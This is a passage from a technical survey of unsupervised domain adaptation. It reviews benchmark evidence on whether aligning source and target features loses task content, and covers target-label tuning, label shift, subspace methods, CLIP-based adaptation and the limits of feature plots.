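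Few studies have run even part of this test across domains, and the two described earlier disagree. Refitting a classifier showed a loss of content in Chen, Wang and colleagues' adversarial features of office photographs, but hardly any in Johansson and colleagues' features of digits. Zeng's tests of projections onto class names used true labels but involved no domain shift.

The evidence for learned splits is weaker. DARSD reports target scores and an ablation whose baseline collapsed, while SPACE reports only target accuracy. Bousmalis and colleagues also show images decoded from the shared and private codes. None of the three studies trained a classifier with target labels on the discarded part, so none measured what content the split removed.

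Some papers still claim that alignment destroys content. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, survey object detection across domains and write that strong alignment can erase structure the task needs and make objects harder to locate. They cite other work for this and don't test it themselves, but they propose two useful ways to measure it. Researchers would report how separable the target features are, and how well the detector classifies objects when given the true boxes. The second measure excludes errors from the earlier stage that proposes boxes.

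They also suggest computing separability from pseudo-labels, which would defeat the purpose. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the source classifier mislabels every target example, yet by those labels the target looks exactly as separable as the source.

### What else changes a target score

A method's final accuracy depends on much more than its alignment loss. For *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) took the published code of several adaptation methods, switched off the adaptation losses and trained on the source data alone. The resulting baselines differed considerably, though they should have been the same. One method's code used a deeper classifier, another averaged its predictions over ten crops of each image, and a third applied stronger augmentation to the source images during training.

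Kalluri and colleagues then ran the methods in a single framework with different backbone networks. On DomainNet's task of adapting from real photographs to clip art, the best adaptation method gave a relative gain of 20% over training on the source domain alone with ResNet-50, but only 7% with Swin, a newer transformer of similar size. Swin with no adaptation reached 55.5% accuracy, slightly above the best published result on ResNet-50, 54.5%. They kept each method's original hyperparameters, which had mostly been chosen for ResNet-50, so retuning might recover some of the lost gain.

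The choice of pretraining data matters as much. The table gives target accuracy for four adaptation methods of different types, all using a ResNet-50 pretrained on a million ImageNet images.

| Method | Photographs to clip art | Bird photographs to drawings | Places in the USA to places in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 41.5% | 50.2% | 34.6% |
| ToAlign | 49.3% | 62.8% | 30.4% |
| MemSAC | 50.8% | 62.9% | 33.0% |
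| MDD | 42.4% | 59.8% | 30.8% |
| DALN | 47.6% | 61.5% | 26.9% |

All four methods help with the changes of style but hurt on the change of continent. A researcher who tested only on drawings and clip art would miss this harm. Pretraining on pictures of places instead of ImageNet raised the unadapted network to 42.0% on the last task, and the four methods still scored below that.

Kalluri and colleagues also found that most methods lose less than a point when they get only a quarter of the unlabelled target data. They think this conflicts with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, which ties the target error to the sample size. But only one term of that bound shrinks as the samples grow, while the divergence between the domains and the best joint error stay the same. One would therefore expect a plateau once the samples are large enough, and more unlabelled data can't correct an alignment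 that pairs the wrong classes.

### Tuning on target labels

A developer has to set an adaptation method's weights, schedule and stopping point without target labels, but published experiments seldom follow this constraint. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers, of which 35 had official code. In 33 of the 35 code bases, model selection used target labels in some form. Six papers reported using a label-free criterion, but the code for five of them used target labels.

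Choosing hyperparameters with target labels gives a large advantage. Musgrave and colleagues ran a hundred random settings per method and task, and chose among them either with target labels or with label-free criteria. One label-free criterion, deep embedded validation, scores a model by its errors on source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. Choosing the DANN's settings this way instead of with target labels lowered its score by 5.5 points on average over eleven tasks, with a standard deviation of 6.5. With target labels, the DANN beat the unadapted network by 5.4 points on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home. Choosing settings without target labels can therefore cancel the gain from adaptation.

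*ADATIME* (Ragab, Eldele and colleagues, 2022) found the same practice in work on time series. Its table lists six of the eleven methods studied as tuned on target labels in the original papers (the text counts five), and three more whose papers don't describe the tuning.

Papers on splitting also tune on target labels, including the domain separation network paper. This doesn't favour splitting over alignment as long as every method is tuned the same way, but a method with more loss weights can gain more from it. DARSD has four losses besides the classifier's, whereas Deep CORAL has one.

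### Alignment against plain training on images

In their main comparison, Musgrave and colleagues tune every method using target labels. The results therefore show the best each method can do on target images that the network did not see in training.

| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| CORAL | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
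| MMD | 72.4% | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| DANN with spectral penalty | 95.9% | 86.1% | 65.3% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| Entropy minimisation | 56.4% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| Minimum class confusion | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

The unadapted network is a much stronger baseline here than in most papers. From webcam to Amazon pictures, it reached 73.2% accuracy and the DANN reached 73.5%, whereas the original papers reported about 61% and 67%. The numbers are only roughly comparable because the splits and averaging differ, but most of the DANN's reported advantage on this task seems to come from a weak baseline.

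The last two methods in the table don't compare the domains. Entropy minimisation trains the network to make confident predictions on target pictures, and minimum class confusion trains it not to split probability between pairs of classes. Both beat every alignment method on Office-Home, but they barely help on MNIST-M, where DANN gains 36 points. They do badly there because the pictures change so much that the network's first predictions are poor.

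This is evidence against the strong form of the criticism. Whole-feature alignment can help a great deal, and a plain DANN outperformed several newer methods, including CDAN on two of the three benchmarks. The comparison also weakens one argument about lost directions. The spectral penalty improved DANN by 5.5 points in its original paper, but here it lowered DANN's results slightly on both sets of object photographs and raised them by two points on the digits. Either the weak directions matter less than the original measurements suggested, or the penalty doesn't protect them.

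Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalisation, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Under equal conditions, no algorithm beat plain training by a significant margin. Plain training minimises the average error over all the sources, with no term for the differences between them. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reprints the results for six of the datasets. Average accuracy is 70.9% for plain training, 71.8% for CORAL and 70.0% for MMD. CORAL's largest gain, from 66.5% to 68.7% on Office-Home, is well outside the margins of error, so matching covariances helped there.

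*ERM++* (2023) raised the baseline again. It treats averaging the weights over training and a gentler start to fine-tuning as ordinary hyperparameters of plain training. With both, plain training outperforms every recent method in the paper's DomainBed comparison. Methods reported to gain a few points over untuned plain training, such as Nguyen and colleagues' mixture of experts, therefore need to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

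The WILDS benchmark contains shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital, a new farm or a new set of wildlife cameras. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its datasets and tested domain-invariant training, self-training and self-supervised pretraining. Many methods did no better than standard supervised training. The only clear successes were on microscope slides of tumours and satellite images, and the successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation. The examples given of these methods, one self-training and one self-supervised, do not align the domains.

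### Time series

Results are more favourable to alignment in Ragab and colleagues' benchmark, which includes the four datasets that the DARSD paper later used. All methods had the same small convolutional network and training length, and a hundred random hyperparameter settings. The table gives macro-F1 for settings chosen using source labels alone.

| Data | No adaptation | Deep CORAL | DANN | CDAN | Local MMD | DIRT-T | Training on target labels |
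|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 65.9 | 85.5 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| WISDM | 48.6 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 41.3 | 59.0 | 53.2 | 98.0 |
| HHAR | 63.1 | 70.0 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 78.6 | 98.6 |
| Sleep stages | 51.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 60.8 | 72.1 |
| Machine faults | 72.5 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 52.6 | 91.3 | 99.4 |

DIRT-T combines an adversary with losses that keep decision boundaries away from dense regions of target data. Including the methods not shown here, only four of the 55 combinations of method and dataset scored below the unadapted network, one of them by less than a tenth of a point. Deep CORAL and DANN, which align whole features and ignore classes, beat the unadapted network on all five datasets.

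Ragab and colleagues conclude that methods which also use class information do better. This holds for the best scores, but three of the four failures in the table come from methods that use predicted classes. CDAN failed on two datasets and the local MMD of Zhu and colleagues on one. With target labels for tuning, the local MMD scored 81.7 on the machine data instead of 52.6, and every method beat the unadapted network on every dataset. Tuning on target labels can therefore hide the failures that pseudo-labels cause.

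Accuracy can also hide missing content, because a classifier can lose the information that identifies a rare class and still classify most examples correctly. On WISDM, where some activities are much rarer than others, CDAN had higher accuracy than several competitors but one of the worst F1 scores.

### Label shift

*RLSbench* (2023) varies the target's class shares while the appearance of each class may also change. Without label shift, popular adaptation methods often outperformed the unadapted network. Their performance degraded as the shift grew, and under severe shift they did worse than the unadapted network. The lower bounds for unequal class shares predict this pattern, and it occurred even though none of the methods was trained to perfect alignment.

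Two simple corrections removed most of the damage. The first draws source batches with equal class shares during training and uses pseudo-labels to roughly balance the target batches. The second adjusts the trained classifier to an estimate of the target's true class shares. The earlier two-class example shows why this works. If half of every target batch is positive, the target mean of s is 0, as in the source, so marginal alignment leaves it unchanged. The second correction then moves the threshold to suit a target that is 90% positive.

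With these corrections, existing methods significantly improved on the unadapted network. Methods designed for this setting, including a reweighted conditional adversary like the one Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose, did worse and often failed to beat the unadapted network. Much of the harm that critics attribute to aligning the whole feature vector therefore comes from the sampling, and a developer can fix it without splitting any features.

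### Subspace methods under equal conditions

Independent tests of splitting methods are rare. Musgrave, Kalluri, Ragab and their colleagues report results for neither the domain separation network nor DARSD. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) include the older linear methods in *SKADA-Bench* and tune every method with criteria that need no target labels. But they chose the criterion for each method by its average target accuracy on the real datasets, so target labels had a small influence.

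The simulated data have two classes in two dimensions, with one kind of shift at a time. In the subspace shift, the target is a flipped copy of the source, and the classes stay separable in both domains after projection onto the diagonal. The data are therefore constructed to have a shared subspace that predicts the label.

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift | Subspace shift |
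|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 88% | 85% | 66% | 19% |
| CORAL | 74% | 70% | 76% | 18% |
| PCA on both domains together | 88% | 85% | 66% | 15% |
| Subspace alignment | 74% | 68% | 80% | 11% |
| TCA | 52% | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Training on target labels | 92% | 93% | 82% | 98% |

Subspace alignment does well when the classes themselves have moved, but it loses 17 points under label shift. On the data with a shared subspace, it is wrong nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The method picks directions by variance and can align two axes in opposite directions, which may have happened here. TCA is the only one of these methods that finds some of the shared direction, but it performs close to chance on the other three shifts.

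On real data, TCA reached only 4% accuracy on Office-31 and 2% on Office-Home. Subspace alignment scored 65% and 57% on these two, against 65% and 56% with no adaptation. Fernando and colleagues reported large gains from subspace alignment on older image features, but those gains did not appear on features from a pretrained network. Subspace alignment raised accuracy on newsgroup posts from 59% to 88% and lowered it slightly on product reviews, from 70% to 67%. On average across the eight real datasets, a linear map that matches means and covariances ranked first and CORAL ranked second. Both align the whole feature vector.

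Lalou and colleagues attribute the success of deep adaptation methods on images to a separation of semantic content from style, but their benchmark does not test this. It reports final accuracy, which the deep methods improved little when they were not tuned on target labels. DANN reached 79% on Office-31 and 59% on Office-Home, compared with 77% and 58% without adaptation. On recordings of brain signals, it reached 41%, compared with 54% without adaptation.

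### Strong pretrained features

By 2026, the best results on the standard image benchmarks came from methods that start with CLIP or a similar model. *COSMO* (2026) uses CLIP to guide adaptation and adapts to the target without using the source data. It reaches 88.4% on Office-Home, 1.3 points more than the strongest method that uses the source data with the same version of CLIP. A method can't directly align source and target features without source data, so direct alignment isn't necessary for a high score.

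*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) includes a baseline that averages the predictions of a source-trained model and CLIP, with no further training. This baseline beat CLIP alone on every dataset except VisDA, where it was 0.9 points worse. Its largest improvement was 7.2 points. The paper's own method, which trains the source model further with CLIP's help, gained another 6.2 points.

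These scores don't show whether the invariant part of a feature holds the content. CLIP's training pictures very probably included product photographs, clip art and sketches of everyday objects, so the target styles were not new to it. The same paper's best results required more than CLIP, so some task-specific content was still missing. *COSMO* also calls Office-31 saturated, and its two versions score 92.7% and 93.0% there. When every method scores about 93%, the benchmark can't distinguish a method that keeps content from one that loses a little.

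### The aesthetic-judgement study

Hayashi and colleagues set a much harder task, since CLIP's captions don't record how much a particular person likes a picture. They use frozen CLIP features and adapt the layers that predict one person's ratings, for instance from artworks to landscapes. The best alignment method nearly doubled the rank correlation, to 0.28, which is about 60% of the score with target labels. On concordance, the best method recovered only 38%.

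This counts against the criticism, since methods that align features without labels helped a good deal, and those that align feature statistics did better than the adversarial ones. Hayashi and colleagues go further and take the result as evidence that personal taste carries over between domains. Their other results make that doubtful. A model trained on other people's ratings in the target domain, which predicts the same score for everybody on a given picture, reached 0.424. Since 0.28 is well below this, the adapted models may have transferred only what most people like. GPT-5.4, which saw the picture and a description of the person but none of the person's ratings, reached 0.275.

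Hayashi and colleagues also plotted the features for two people before and after adaptation from art to landscapes. Before adaptation, a nearly black abstract artwork and a dark landscape painting lay close together. Afterwards, the landscape painting had moved towards the landscape pictures, and the abstract work had moved away from them. They suggest that alignment rearranged the features by meaning rather than by surface appearance.

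The evidence is one pair of pictures, chosen for illustration and described as anecdotal. A painted landscape also resembles photographs of landscapes in layout and colour, which alone could explain the movement. More importantly, the label in this task is a rating, so grouping pictures by subject preserves the relevant content only if a person's ratings depend on the subject, and the plot doesn't show that.

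### What feature plots can support

Many adaptation papers plot the features with t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE places the examples on a flat map so that close neighbours in feature space stay close, and UMAP does something similar from a graph of nearest neighbours. Authors usually colour the points by domain and treat thorough mixing as success. Mixing suggests that the domains' marginal feature distributions match, which the alignment loss already enforces. The features in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample would also mix perfectly.

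Colouring the points by true class is more informative, but the plot can still fail to show class information that the features contain. Suppose a feature vector has 128 coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and two classes whose means differ by 4 along one of them. A linear classifier errs only 2.3% of the time. The squared distance between two examples averages 256 if they share a class and 272 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 32. Neighbours are therefore only slightly more likely to share a class, and a map based on neighbours would show one mixed cloud.

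The opposite error occurs with methods that train on pseudo-labels. These methods tighten the clusters the model predicts, so compact, well-separated clusters appear whether the labels are right or wrong. A researcher who has the true target labels to colour the map can also train a classifier and report its accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the map was drawn.

In Duan and colleagues' online retailer example, a t-SNE map clearly separates the customers from before and after the promotion, which shows that the mix of customers changed. The map doesn't show that the relation between large email discounts and the outcome had reversed. Duan and colleagues found the reversal by training a second model on the later customers' actual outcomes and comparing how the two models used each feature, which requires target labels.

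### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

Alignment and splitting should differ most when class proportions change, when a feature reverses its relation to the label, or when useful content looks different in each domain. The usual image benchmarks include little of the first two kinds of shift. According to Sagawa and colleagues, these benchmarks pair photographs with sketches, cartoons or product images; computer renderings with photographs; and one digit dataset with another. The same kinds of object appear in a new style, which is close to what alignment methods assume.

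Benchmark designers sometimes remove difficult cases. In WISDM, some people never performed certain activities, and Ragab and colleagues excluded them so that every domain would contain every class. That makes sense for comparing methods that all assume shared classes, but when a developer adapts a model to one new user, that user will often be like the people who were excluded.

In DomainBed's coloured version of MNIST, colour predicts the label in one direction in two domains and in the opposite direction in the third. The 2022 paper reprints results for seven algorithms, including CORAL, MMD and a method designed to find invariant predictors. All seven scored between 51.5% and 52.1% on this dataset, and plain training scored 51.5%.
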